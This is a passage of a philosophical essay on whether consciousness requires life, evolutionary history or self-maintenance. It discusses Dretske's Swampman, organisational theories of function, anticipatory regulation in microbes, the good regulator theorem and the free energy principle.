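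The objection is stronger against Seth's attempt to get from explanation to necessity. Metabolism can't by itself explain why someone was conscious at noon but not in deep sleep at midnight, because it was going on both times. For the same reason, researchers can't learn from comparing the two states that consciousness depends on metabolism. Seth can still say that metabolism is a background requirement, but he needs other evidence for that.

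Other commentators dispute the premise that only living systems have the features. According to the blog post, Schwitzgebel thinks a robot could engage in autopoiesis and that desktop computers arguably already do. The claim about desktop computers is hard to accept if autopoiesis has the meaning Maturana and Varela gave it, since a desktop computer doesn't make its own chips or case. Seth writes that a robot might have to regulate its energy supply and keep itself intact without being autopoietic. He thinks synthetic biology comes closest to designing an autopoietic system, but so far biologists have modified existing cells rather than made new ones from scratch.

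A robot that continually rebuilt all its parts and its own boundary would be a better example. Seth could call it alive, since he doesn't require life to be carbon-based. Whether or not we call it alive, the robot would maintain itself, so it could not show that consciousness is possible without self-maintenance.

Kleiner objects more broadly in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that many of the features Seth discusses are unique to living things only for now. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, and they are building hardware that runs in continuous time and relies on fine differences in timing. Biological naturalists may therefore soon have to count some machines as alive, unless they keep switching to whatever features machines still lack.

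Kleiner's solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. He starts from a definition of functionalism by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which describes organisms as a kind of abstract computer, and allows any mathematical description instead. Functionalism in this broad sense is true if there is a kind of description that meets three conditions:

- Every organism that can feel pain has a description of that kind.
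- No such organism divides into parts that each have one.
- An organism with such a description is in pain when, and only when, it receives certain sensory inputs.

On Kleiner's definition, biological naturalism is true if no description meets all three conditions. He thinks this would prevent artificial systems from being conscious because of how they are built, to the extent that building something requires a formal description of it.

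The definition avoids the dilemma, but it no longer captures what biological naturalists believe. Suppose that pain sometimes arose from the brain's own activity, without any particular sensory input. No description would then meet the third condition, so biological naturalism would be true by definition, even though we would have learned nothing about whether pain requires life. People can also make things without a formal description, as bakers made bread for thousands of years before anyone could describe yeast.

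It is hard to find a feature that makes both of Dung's premises plausible. Autopoiesis is the feature most plausibly unique to living systems, but it continues in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia, so there is little direct evidence that consciousness depends on it. Brain rhythms vary with attention and wakefulness, so they are a more plausible requirement for consciousness, but Godfrey-Smith accepts that they might occur in hardware that is not fully alive.

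In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel (2026) presses biological naturalists to say why living material matters for consciousness. Suppose frogs are conscious. If living material matters because it gives frogs abilities that computers can't have, no ordinary computer could match everything a frog can do. Schwitzgebel admits that computers are not especially good at acting in a complicated world in real time, but he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't catch up. If living material matters for some other reason, a computer could match all of a frog's psychological abilities and still feel nothing. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks biological naturalists need to argue for it.

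A frog also digests flies, heals its wounds and replaces its own cells. A robot could hop and hunt perfectly without doing any of these things. Seth has reason to think these differences matter, because he thinks experience helps an animal regulate its living body. But this claim is about animals, and it leaves open whether a robot without a living body could have experience that did something else.

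## The view that evolutionary history is itself part of what makes a state conscious

Some things are what they are because of how they came about. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that experience is like this, and that a brain state is an experience partly because of what natural selection favoured in the creature's ancestors. If he was right, a certain history is one of the things consciousness requires. The choice between history and necessity is then a false one, because it depends on evolution being only a cause of consciousness, separate from what consciousness requires.

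### What a trait is for

Dretske's view depends on a theory of biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. According to the selected-effect theory, this is because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals have hearts today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that the theory allows for malfunction. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete the hormone melatonin, but secreting it is still the gland's function. Functions can also lapse, as with penguins' flippers, which descend from limbs that selection shaped for flight. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection, to avoid implying that flippers are for flying.

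The philosopher Ruth Millikan used functions of this kind to explain how something in the head can be about something outside it. A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that controls the tongue uses it. On Millikan's account, the signal represents frog food because the tongue mechanism fed the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food. A frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has therefore made a mistake. If the signal simply meant whatever caused it, it would mean "food or dirt", and snapping at dirt wouldn't be a mistake.

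### From meaning to feeling

To extend this idea to experience, Dretske needs two claims. One is that what an experience is like consists entirely in what it represents. In *Experience as Representation*, he considers someone who hallucinates a pink rat. Nothing in the room is pink and rat-shaped, and presumably nothing in the person's brain is pink. Dretske thinks the brain represents something as pink and rat-shaped, just as a book can contain a story about dragons without containing any dragons.

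The other claim is that a state represents something only if its function is to indicate it. In *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, McIntyre (1999) gives the example of a thermometer that reads below freezing for long enough that it may also indicate that sweater sales will rise. It still represents only temperature, because that is what people designed it to indicate. Nobody designed our senses, so Dretske holds that their functions come from natural selection. As Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske ties experiences to functions that a species inherits, and thoughts to functions that an individual acquires by learning. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult in the same place, but only the adult believes that it is a tree.

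The claim that feeling is representation has attracted most of the criticism. McIntyre points out that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. If both hands represent the same temperature, the difference in feeling must come from something else. Dretske could answer as he does about two trees of equal size, one twice as far away. They look the same size, yet the nearer one takes up more of the view, and he says the experience represents both facts. Similarly, each hand might represent the water's temperature relative to the hand's. This seems a reasonable answer, but it has nothing to do with ancestors, since someone could accept that feeling is representation and still deny that representation depends on the past.

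### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson concluded that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, since it had never met them, and that it would mean nothing by the sounds it made.

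Davidson's concern was that Swampman had no personal past. Millikan, who had described a similar duplicate in 1984, was more concerned that it had no ancestors. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she argues that none of Swampman's organs has a function. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking, so he can't use it correctly or incorrectly. She concludes that he doesn't think.

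Dretske's theory implies that Swampman doesn't feel anything either, because it holds that experiences are states with inherited functions, and Swampman has inherited nothing. Dretske accepts this kind of result. In a passage McIntyre quotes, he says that two heads could be physically indistinguishable and yet "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not".

He accepts it for two reasons. First, he thinks we already agree about similar cases, such as a whirlwind that happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge would move as the tank emptied, but measuring fuel would not be its function, so it would not represent the fuel level. Second, he can't see how anyone could explain representation by a creature's present internal state alone. If representation depends on the past and experience is representation, experience depends on the past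 too.

### Whether a perfect duplicate could feel nothing

If Swampman touched a hot stove, he would scream, pull his hand away and later describe the pain in detail. It is very hard to believe that he would feel nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find it plausible that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on their inner physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman would feel whatever Davidson would have felt.

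The philosopher Karen Neander argues that our intuitions about Swampman come from habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the result of selection, so we automatically assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing and that his brain states are about things. This may well explain our intuitions about his eyes, but it doesn't explain our intuition about the stove, because we don't usually decide whether someone is in pain by working out what their nerves are for.

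Millikan and Neander also compare a Swampman with thoughts to water without H2O, which is easy to imagine but impossible. Dretske could say the same about a Swampman with feelings. But chemists found something in water that a lookalike would lack, whereas no examination of Swampman's body could distinguish it from Davidson's. The comparison shows that Dretske's view could be true even though it seems false, but it provides no evidence that it is true.

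Another defence, from the philosopher David Papineau, is that the selected-effect theory is about what mental states are in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts does not threaten it. Applied to experience, this defence would allow that Swampman could have experiences without a history of selection. It would therefore give up the claim that makes Dretske's view interesting here, which is that every possible experience requires such a history.

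Dretske argues that introspection can't show that experience is independent of history. Skokowski explains that, for Dretske, people can be aware of red without a concept of it, but need the concept to be aware that they are experiencing red. What a concept is about depends on the thinker's history, so introspective access to experience depends on history too. This is a good reason not to treat introspection as decisive. But a burn presumably hurts a baby who has no concept of pain, and the question about Swampman is whether his burn hurts, not whether he knows that it does.

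Millikan's claim is harder to defend when it is extended from thought to feeling. She takes seriously the worry that the argument about Swampman is only about words. William James once described campers who agreed about everything that had happened but disagreed over whether one of them had "gone round" a squirrel that kept turning to face him from the other side of a tree. Similarly, two people could agree on everything Swampman's brain does and disagree only about whether to call it thinking. But whether he is in pain doesn't seem to depend on how we use the word.

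Millikan replies that which things belong to the same kind is a question for the sciences. Psychologists can learn about people in general by studying a few of them, because humans are copies of earlier humans and selection keeps them alike. Swampman isn't part of that lineage. But she grants that he and Davidson belong to another kind, defined by their inner make-up, and that we can infer a great deal about one from the other, including that Swampman speaks French with an accent. Her argument makes belief and thought depend on lineage, but if pain depends on inner make-up instead, Swampman can feel it.

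### How the past could matter now

Some philosophers find it mysterious that the past could affect present experience. Dretske answers with an analogy to photographs. Two physically indistinguishable photographs can show different people if the sitters were identical twins. Which twin a photograph shows depends on who was in front of the camera, which is an ordinary physical fact about the photograph's relation to something else. Similarly, the past can be part of what makes a burn hurt without acting on the burn now.

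This removes the mystery, but if hurting depends on the past, it seems to make no difference to what happens next. A photograph works equally well as a bookmark whichever twin it shows, and Davidson and Swampman would pull their hands off the stove equally fast even if only Davidson felt pain. Dretske can't easily reply that pain mattered earlier, by helping ancestors survive, because as Skokowski describes Dretske's view, selection favoured states that indicated useful things, not consciousness itself.

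New traits raise a further difficulty. Suppose a mutation gives a fish a cell that responds to ultraviolet light, and the fish finds more food as a result. Selection has not yet favoured the cell, so the cell has no selected-effect function, and on Dretske's view the fish experiences nothing through it. Many generations later, descendants with exactly the same cell might have ultraviolet experiences, so a new kind of experience would have begun without any change in the animals' bodies.

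On Millikan's theory, a new thing can take its function from whatever produces it. A honeybee's dance can have the function of directing other bees to a particular patch of flowers, even if no bee has danced that exact dance before, because bees have mechanisms for producing dances that match the location of nectar. But a mutation is an error in copying, and the fish has no mechanism whose function was to produce the new cell. Learning can also create functions within a lifetime, but Dretske uses those to explain thoughts rather than experiences.

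A defender of Dretske could say that the change is gradual, so looking for the first fish with the new experience is a mistake, like looking for the hair whose loss makes a man bald. This answers the demand for a sharp boundary, but it is still odd that two fish with identical bodies could differ in what they feel only because one of them lived much later.

### Functions that need no ancestors

If Dretske's problems come from relying on the past, a theory of function based on the present might avoid them. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, complain that a selected-effect function tells us nothing about what a trait is doing for its owner now. Their alternative starts with self-maintenance. A candle flame helps to keep itself burning, so it exists partly because of what it does. But everything in the flame contributes to one overall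 pattern, and they don't think its parts have separate functions. Organisms make many different parts that contribute in different ways. On their account, a trait has a function if and only if:

1. it helps to maintain the organisation of the system it belongs to;
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system makes distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

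A heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen helps to maintain an animal, but the animal doesn't produce it, so oxygen is useful without having a function.

The two theories of function usually assign the same functions, because an organism's most basic ways of maintaining itself tend also to be the oldest. They differ over a trait that selection once favoured but that no longer does anything, since only the selected-effect theory assigns it a function. They also differ over the fish's new cell. On the organisational account, if the cell helps to keep the fish alive and the fish's body maintains it, it has a function even before there are later generations.

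The organisational account has more trouble with reproduction, because a salmon's eggs do nothing to keep the salmon alive. Mossio and colleagues suggest that reproductive traits have functions within a larger system made up of successive generations, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. They returned to the problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

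Swampman's heart would have a function on this account, though perhaps not at the first instant. Lightning made the heart, so it doesn't yet fully meet the second condition. But his blood soon nourishes the heart muscle, and his cells start to replace its worn-out proteins. So a heart can have a function even if its owner has no ancestors, though it may first have to exist for a very short time.

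Mossio and colleagues offer a theory of function and don't mention experience. To turn it into a rival to Dretske's view, we would have to add that experiences are states whose organisational function is to inform a self-maintaining system about itself or its surroundings. We would have to defend that claim separately, since their theory doesn't explain why a state with such a function should feel like anything.

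### Comparing the verdicts

With that addition, each theory of function in the table below yields a theory of experience. The table also includes computational functionalism, on which the right computation is enough for consciousness. Assuming that an ordinary dog is conscious, the table shows what each view implies about a duplicate of the dog formed by chance and about a machine that predicts its inputs but does nothing to maintain itself.

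| Case | Selected-effect view | Organisational view | Computational functionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Its chance duplicate | Not conscious | Conscious, perhaps after a brief delay | Conscious |
| Machine that predicts but does not maintain itself | Not conscious, if its functions come only from its designers | Not conscious | Conscious if it carries out the right computation |

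As the table shows, believing that the duplicate feels something counts against Dretske's view. It doesn't support computational functionalism over the organisational view, because both imply that the duplicate feels something. Nor does it show that experience is possible without self-maintenance, since the duplicate dog breathes, digests and heals just as the original did.

The table also shows that needing an evolutionary past is different from needing to stay alive. The selected-effect view excludes the machine because its functions, like a thermometer's, come from its designers, not because it fails to maintain itself. Suppose a factory that ran without people copied such machines with occasional errors, and those with more accurate sensors left more copies. Their sensors could then acquire selected-effect functions, even if the factory did all the maintenance. Dretske's view would no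 longer rule out experience in these machines, but the organisational view still would.

The two views based on function agree about the ordinary dog and the designed machine, so neither case helps us choose between them. They disagree about new mutations, which do occur, but to use such a case we would need a way to tell whether a new sense that a fish gains by mutation comes with experience. Every being known to be conscious has ancestors, but this doesn't support Dretske's view, because the history-versus-necessity argument applies to ancestors as much as to self-maintenance.

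The table's answers about the machine only restate the dispute. On the organisational view, the machine is not conscious, because that view assumes consciousness requires self-maintenance. Computational functionalists assume that the right computation is enough, so they count the machine as conscious if it carries out that computation. The table gives no reason to accept either requirement to someone who already rejects it.

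## How self-maintaining organisms came to predict

Self-maintenance may require prediction, in which case every organism has to predict in some way, and prediction is much older than brains. Prediction can also occur without self-maintenance, as it does in weather-forecasting computers.

Imagine a cell that holds 10 units of fuel and burns 1 unit a minute. Its usual food is running out. There is another food nearby, but the cell needs 12 minutes to build the enzyme that digests it. If the cell starts building when the old food fails, its fuel lasts 10 minutes and it dies 2 minutes before the enzyme is ready. If it starts 3 minutes earlier, the enzyme is ready 9 minutes after the food fails, and the cell survives with 1 unit left. The cell survives if:

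```
burn rate × (delay − head start) < fuel in store
```

With these figures, the head start has to be more than 2 minutes, so the cell must respond to a shortage before it happens. The delay in building the enzyme makes this necessary. The cell could wait until the food failed if the enzyme took only 8 minutes to build, or if the cell stored 13 units of fuel, burned fuel half as fast, or kept some of the second enzyme ready at all times. This cell must therefore start early because of its particular fuel supply and enzyme production, not simply because it is alive.

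Whether anticipation helps an organism also depends on its environment. *Biological Prescience* (2021), a review of anticipation in organisms, points out that an organism in an unchanging world would have nothing to anticipate. Where conditions change quickly and erratically, some organisms switch between responses at random instead of anticipating the changes. Anticipation is most useful when changes follow a reliable pattern and the organism takes a long time to respond.

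In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) doubt that an organism could survive for long just by slowing its metabolism. They describe a creature that meets every shortage by lowering its metabolic rate and never acts on its surroundings. As food dwindles, its metabolic rate keeps falling until it starves, unless it lives somewhere that always suits it. This is a good argument that organisms have to act on their surroundings, but they could still wait to act until something had gone wrong.

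### Preparation in single cells

Yeast faces a less severe version of the imaginary cell's problem. In a mixture of glucose and galactose, it uses the glucose first, and it needs a different set of genes to use the galactose. For *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* (2015), Wang, Atolia and colleagues grew 43 strains in equal amounts of the two sugars and measured each culture's density every ten minutes for 44 hours. Some strains switched to galactose without a pause in growth, while others almost stopped growing, and the slowest took about nine hours to recover.

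The researchers then added a fluorescent marker that showed when the galactose genes switched on. The genes began to switch on 3.0 hours before the glucose ran out in a strain with a short pause, and 1.7 hours after it ran out in a strain with a long pause. Across 15 strains, those that began earlier tended to have shorter pauses. These early strains took longer to complete the switch, so their advantage came entirely from starting earlier.

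Preparing early by making the galactose proteins also slows growth while there is still glucose to use. The strain that waits stops growing for a while and then resumes. In these conditions, preparing early helps yeast compete with other yeast, but they can survive without it.

Bacteria can also respond to one event in a way that prepares them for a different one. *The cognitive cell* (Lyon, 2015) describes an experiment on the gut bacterium *E. coli* that Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues published in 2008. These bacteria warm to about 37 degrees when they enter a mammal's mouth and run short of oxygen later, in the gut. Tagkopoulos's team found that warming alone shifted the activity of many genes in the direction that suits low oxygen, which would serve no purpose in a cell that responded only to present conditions.

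The team then bred the bacteria in conditions where warming came with more oxygen instead of less. According to Wang and colleagues, the bacteria lost the link between the two responses. Amir Mitchell and colleagues found something similar in 2009. *E. coli* usually encounters the sugar lactose before maltose, and lactose switches on the genes for using both, while maltose switches on only the genes for using maltose. When the team repeatedly exposed the bacteria to lactose without maltose, later generations stopped preparing for maltose. Mitchell's team also studied yeast, in which an early stress prepares the cells for the one that usually follows, but the later stress does not prepare them for the earlier one.

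Bacteria can lose these responses, which is good evidence that they had them because warmth predicted low oxygen. If warming affected the low-oxygen genes only because of some unavoidable quirk of chemistry, breeding the bacteria in an environment where that relationship was reversed should have made little difference. Instead, the link disappeared once warmth stopped being a reliable sign of low oxygen. The bacteria went on living without it, so this prediction was useful to them in the gut but not necessary for survival.

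These responses may have begun as accidents. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* (2022) explains that the proteins that control genes often bind to the wrong stretch of DNA, so a signal that normally controls one set of genes can affect another. If the second set usually becomes useful soon afterwards, selection could strengthen the mistaken binding. Cells that happened to respond early would leave more descendants, without any cell having to work out that one event follows another.

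A slime mould can pick up a pattern within its own lifetime. In 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues reported exposing *Physarum*, a large single cell that crawls over surfaces, to three spells of unfavourable conditions at regular intervals. It slowed down each time. The researchers then kept conditions favourable, and it slowed down again when the fourth spell would have come. The slime mould had not evolved to follow that particular schedule, though selection presumably produced whatever internal rhythms made the response possible.

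Some cells anticipate events by keeping time. Certain cyanobacteria take nitrogen from the air using an enzyme that oxygen inhibits. Their photosynthesis releases oxygen, so they photosynthesize and take in nitrogen at different times of day. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, an internal clock raises the enzyme's activity just before dark.

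Despite these examples, there is little evidence that cells anticipate everything they can. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* (2022) counts only two earlier studies that reported anticipation in *E. coli*. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* describes a systematic search in another species. The researchers compared 203 pairs of growing conditions, looking for cases in which one condition switched on genes needed only in the other. They found two possible cases, and in the clearer one the bacterium probably just couldn't tell two similar foods apart. The search could have missed real anticipation, since the pairs were laboratory conditions that need not follow one another in nature. Even so, it suggests that much of what bacteria do is not preparation for later conditions.

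### What a good regulator has to contain

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known attempt to show that every successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. It concludes that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Their theorem concerns a regulator whose responses, R, combine with the states of a system, S, to produce outcomes, Z. They measure success by how little the outcomes vary, using entropy:

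```
H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)
```

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum covers all the outcomes. If the same outcome always occurs, H(Z) is zero. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible H(Z) follows a mapping from S to R, which means it has one fixed response for each state of the system.

Suppose a heater keeps a room at 20 degrees by running on high on cold days, running on low on mild days and staying off on hot days. If it instead ran on high or low at random on cold days, the room would sometimes be at 20 degrees and sometimes at 15. Always using the setting that led to the more common temperature would make the temperature vary less, so the random heater can't be optimal. If both settings led to the same temperature, the randomness would do no harm, but always using the same setting would be simpler. The simplest optimal heater therefore follows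 a fixed rule, with one setting for each kind of day, and this rule is all that "model" means in the theorem.

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than their paper's title suggests. They admit that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A living thing with a long evolutionary history may well be unnecessarily complex. A fixed rule also need not represent how the system works or what it will do next. Success means only that outcomes vary little, so a heater that kept the room at a constant 60 degrees would be as successful as one that kept it at 20. The blog post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes the researcher John Wentworth, who calls the paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He points out that the title's claim is false if making a model means reconstructing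 how a system works from information about it.

Conant and Ashby describe two ways a cow regulates its blood temperature. A reflex in the brain generates heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If an icy wind blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood, so the blood temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby argue that a regulator that waits for errors can never remove all variation, whereas one that responds to their causes can in principle be perfect. But a cow can survive a small drop in blood temperature, so the brain reflex alone may be enough to keep it alive in mild weather.

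Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator, including an organism that regulates its own body. They take an agent in state x and surroundings in state y, and let G be the set of combinations that count as good. For an animal, G might contain every combination in which its temperature is safe. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set R inside G that the agent and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. An observer can then assign a belief to the agent in each state:

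```
ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }
```

ψ(x), the belief assigned to an agent in state x, is the set of all states its surroundings might be in, given that the pair is in R. When the agent senses something and changes state, this belief changes too. The new belief keeps every possibility consistent with both the old belief and the new evidence, so the agent behaves like a careful reasoner that sometimes forgets.

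The proof works because the beliefs are another way of writing down R, so even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so it always "believes" the same thing, and Virgo and colleagues agree that this belief is hardly worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes as she finds clues and rules out suspects. Most organisms probably fall between the two.

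The theorem therefore shows that any organism that keeps itself within safe limits can be described as having a model of its surroundings, but not that it uses a model to stay within those limits. Virgo and colleagues also say that an observer chooses what counts as good, and that different observers could assign different goals to the same system. Enactivists would object that a bacterium's survival is its own goal, whoever observes it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that letting G contain all the states in which the system still exists might express this idea.

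### Predictive processing and free energy

Predictive processing began as a theory about brains. In the usual version, higher levels of the brain predict the signals coming from lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the difference, called the prediction error. The brain also estimates how reliable each signal is and gives more weight to errors in reliable ones. It can reduce an error by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by acting to change the signal. For example, if a light is brighter than predicted, a person can revise the prediction or switch the light off.

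The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, which extends this idea from brains to anything that persists. Its central quantity is surprise, which here means how improbable a sensory input is according to a model, whether or not anybody is astonished. A fish on dry land is in a highly surprising state for a fish. Corcoran and colleagues explain that an organism can't calculate surprise directly, since it would need exhaustive knowledge of everything that affects its senses. It can instead reduce a quantity called variational free energy, F, which is never lower than surprise:

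```
F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(s, x)]
  = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]
  ≥ −ln p(s)
```

- s is the sensory input and x is its hidden cause, such as how much food is in the water.
- p(s, x) is the generative model, which gives the probability of each combination of input and cause.
- p(s) is the total probability of the input under that model, and −ln p(s), its negative natural logarithm, is the surprise.
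- q(x) is the set of probabilities that the system's internal state currently assigns to the causes, and E_q is an average weighted by those probabilities.
- p(x | s) is what Bayes' rule says the probabilities should be, given the input.
- D measures the mismatch between q(x) and p(x | s). It is never negative, so F can't be lower than the surprise.

Suppose a cell's model assigns a probability of 0.8 to rich water and 0.2 to poor water. Its food receptor is empty a quarter of the time in rich water and three quarters of the time in poor water. The probability of an empty receptor is then 0.35, and the surprise is about 1.05. If the receptor is empty and the cell still assigns 0.8 to rich water, F is about 1.17. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of rich water to about 0.57, and if the cell adopts that figure, F falls to 1.05. To lower F further, the cell has to act, because changing its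 estimate again won't help. If it swims until the receptor is full and then updates its estimate, F falls to about 0.43.

None of this shows that the cell contains the model or does the calculation. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a system can behave as if it minimised free energy without computing it. Similarly, a thrown ball can follow a curve described by an equation without containing or solving that equation.

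The problem is worse because the description applies so widely. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) illustrates persistence with a drop of oil in water, which keeps a size that we can measure repeatedly, whereas a drop of ink soon disperses. Friston argues that anything that keeps returning to certain characteristic states must act so as to minimise surprise, and that we can therefore describe it as inferring the causes of what affects it. He calls this a deflationary account of everything that exists. But if we measure surprise by the states a system usually occupies, then "it avoids surprising states" mostly means that it usually occupies the states it usually occupies. This is true even of the oil drop, which nobody would expect to contain a predictor.

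To find a predictor, researchers have to look at how a system works. *What Predictive Brains Inherit* (Gómez-Sena, 2026) describes a clear example in weakly electric fish. These fish sense objects by emitting electric pulses, which also stimulate their own sensors. When the brain commands a pulse, it sends a copy of the command to a sensory area. That area builds up a negative image of the signal the pulse is likely to cause and uses it to cancel that signal, which makes signals from other sources easier to detect. The sensory area therefore carries a prediction, and researchers can trace how the fish uses it.

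### The spider and the coral

If animals act to avoid surprise, it is puzzling that they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer is that an animal would get hungry, and its hunger would become more and more surprising. This answer doesn't work for Godfrey-Smith's example of a male funnel-web spider, who can stay in his den without starving because he catches prey that passes by. But no female will come to him, so he has to go out into a much less predictable world to mate, and males that always avoided surprise would leave no offspring.

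Seth answers the dark-room objection by arguing that an organism must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith responds that reproduction doesn't serve to keep anything the same. The spider's body is well regulated in the den.

We need natural selection to explain why male funnel-web spiders leave home to mate. A defender of the free energy principle could say that going out to mate is part of a male's characteristic life, so staying at home would be the surprising choice. Corcoran and colleagues do hold that an organism values the states its kind of organism expects to occupy. But the principle would also have been consistent with males staying at home all their lives.

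Godfrey-Smith also considers corals that release their eggs and sperm into the sea in response to environmental cues. The eggs and sperm are wasted unless neighbouring corals release theirs at the same time. The coral never senses whether its timing was right, so a well-timed release can't make its later sensory input more predictable. One could reply that the feedback reaches the population instead, because genes for good timing become more common. Godfrey-Smith thinks "prediction" then becomes a metaphor and no longer has any implications for how individual corals should behave.

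Godfrey-Smith is right that these actions don't serve to make sensory input predictable. But the coral is still a good example of anticipation, because it responds to a present cue in a way that helps only if other corals are about to spawn. The bacteria that prepare for low oxygen when they get warm do something similar. Organisms can prepare for the future without acting to reduce surprise. Godfrey-Smith also allows that predictive processing may be a good theory of perception in many animals. Neither the spider nor the coral needs to reproduce to stay alive, so some of the anticipation that selection produces isn't for self-maintenance.

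### From reacting to considering what is absent

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished reacting from anticipating in his 1985 book *Anticipatory Systems*. He defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its present state according to the model's predictions about a later time. One of his examples is a chain of chemical reactions in which the first substance activates the enzyme for a later step, so that the enzyme is ready when its material arrives. The amount of the first substance serves as a forecast of the material that will reach the later step.

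Rosen's definition requires a system to contain a model, whereas the free energy principle can be satisfied merely because an outside observer can describe the system as predicting. But the model can be very simple. The yeast strains that switched early seem to have done so because they respond to galactose at higher glucose levels than other strains do. Calling this a model of the future is generous, since it is only a sensor setting. It does a little of what a model does, though, because the setting is useful only if falling glucose is a sign that the glucose will soon be gone.

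Corcoran and colleagues describe a series of imaginary creatures that progresses from such simple mechanisms to thinking about what is absent. The first is a simplified *E. coli*, which finds food by swimming and tumbling and always expects food to be plentiful. A brief fluctuation in the signal can send it tumbling out of a good patch.

The second creature has an internal clock and a further level of processing that tracks slower changes. Its surroundings get colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy. Over time it shifts its energy-intensive chemical work to the warmer hours and starts winding down before the temperature drops. On an unusually cold morning it still becomes active at the normal time, although its senses indicate that this is wasteful. On average, it does better by following the pattern than by reacting to a single reading.

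Physiologists call this kind of regulation allostasis, or stability through change. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling and the epidemiologist Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988 because they thought the traditional idea of homeostasis, in which the body corrects departures from a set point, was too rigid. Human blood pressure and body temperature rise and fall over the day, and an animal that notices a predator prepares to run or fight before anything has happened to its body. Corcoran and colleagues adopt an account in which higher brain circuits change the levels that lower reflexes maintain, so the animal tolerates a racing heart to avoid being eaten. Seth thinks conscious perception grew out of this kind of regulation.

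The second creature can still prepare only for patterns that it or its ancestors have met, while the third can compare actions it has not taken. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of food. The third creature predicts what would happen if it tumbled in a sunny place or in a shady one, then chooses between them. It may also act just to find out which situation it is in. Free energy, as defined above, depends on the creature's current input. To choose between plans, the creature has to estimate the free energy expected after each one, so it needs a model of the consequences of its own actions.

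Corcoran and colleagues think cognition begins with the third creature. They don't claim that life requires cognition, and they regard the free energy principle as compatible with different views of how the two are related. They admit that real organisms don't match the three creatures exactly. *E. coli* combines several kinds of information and shows signs of daily rhythms, so perhaps nothing alive today is as simple as the first creature. If experiments showed that bacteria gather information in order to plan where to swim, Corcoran and colleagues would count bacteria as cognitive.

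Friston makes a similar distinction but connects it with consciousness. In his example, a virus persists and adapts but probably isn't conscious because, unlike a vegan, it doesn't model the consequences of what it might do. His account therefore doesn't imply that oil drops are conscious, but he still needs to explain why comparing possible futures should involve experience, since a chess program also compares the results of moves it hasn't made.

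### What each new ability demands

Gómez-Sena tries to explain why evolution moved toward prediction. He argues that each expansion of what organisms can do creates demands that any later form has to meet somehow, although evolution didn't have to produce any particular animal. Reproduction, for example, requires a regular supply of matter and energy, but not movement. A large, fast-moving animal's nerves and muscles take time to respond, so the world has changed by the time it reacts. It therefore has to anticipate, though this doesn't require any particular kind of brain.

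As with the cell that has 12 minutes to wait, the delay makes a head start necessary, but different mechanisms could provide one. Gómez-Sena adds that new mechanisms build on earlier ones. A multicellular animal uses the chemistry its cells already have, and selection has settled what an animal can sense and what it treats as good or bad before it learns anything. He also thinks that trying things out becomes less harmful over time. Natural selection removes a bad behavior through the deaths of organisms that have it, an animal that learns may only be injured by trying it, and one that can rehearse an action in its head uses only a little energy.

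To check that the account is coherent, Gómez-Sena ran a computer simulation in which creatures inherited a starting point and, in some runs, could also learn during their lives. All six populations that could learn reached a set level of competence between generations 5 and 13, while none of the six that couldn't learn reached it within 50 generations. Learners that inherited an evolved starting point also needed about three fewer steps on average than those starting from zero. The simulation shows that inherited and learned predictions can work together as he describes but, as he says, it isn't evidence that evolution took this route.

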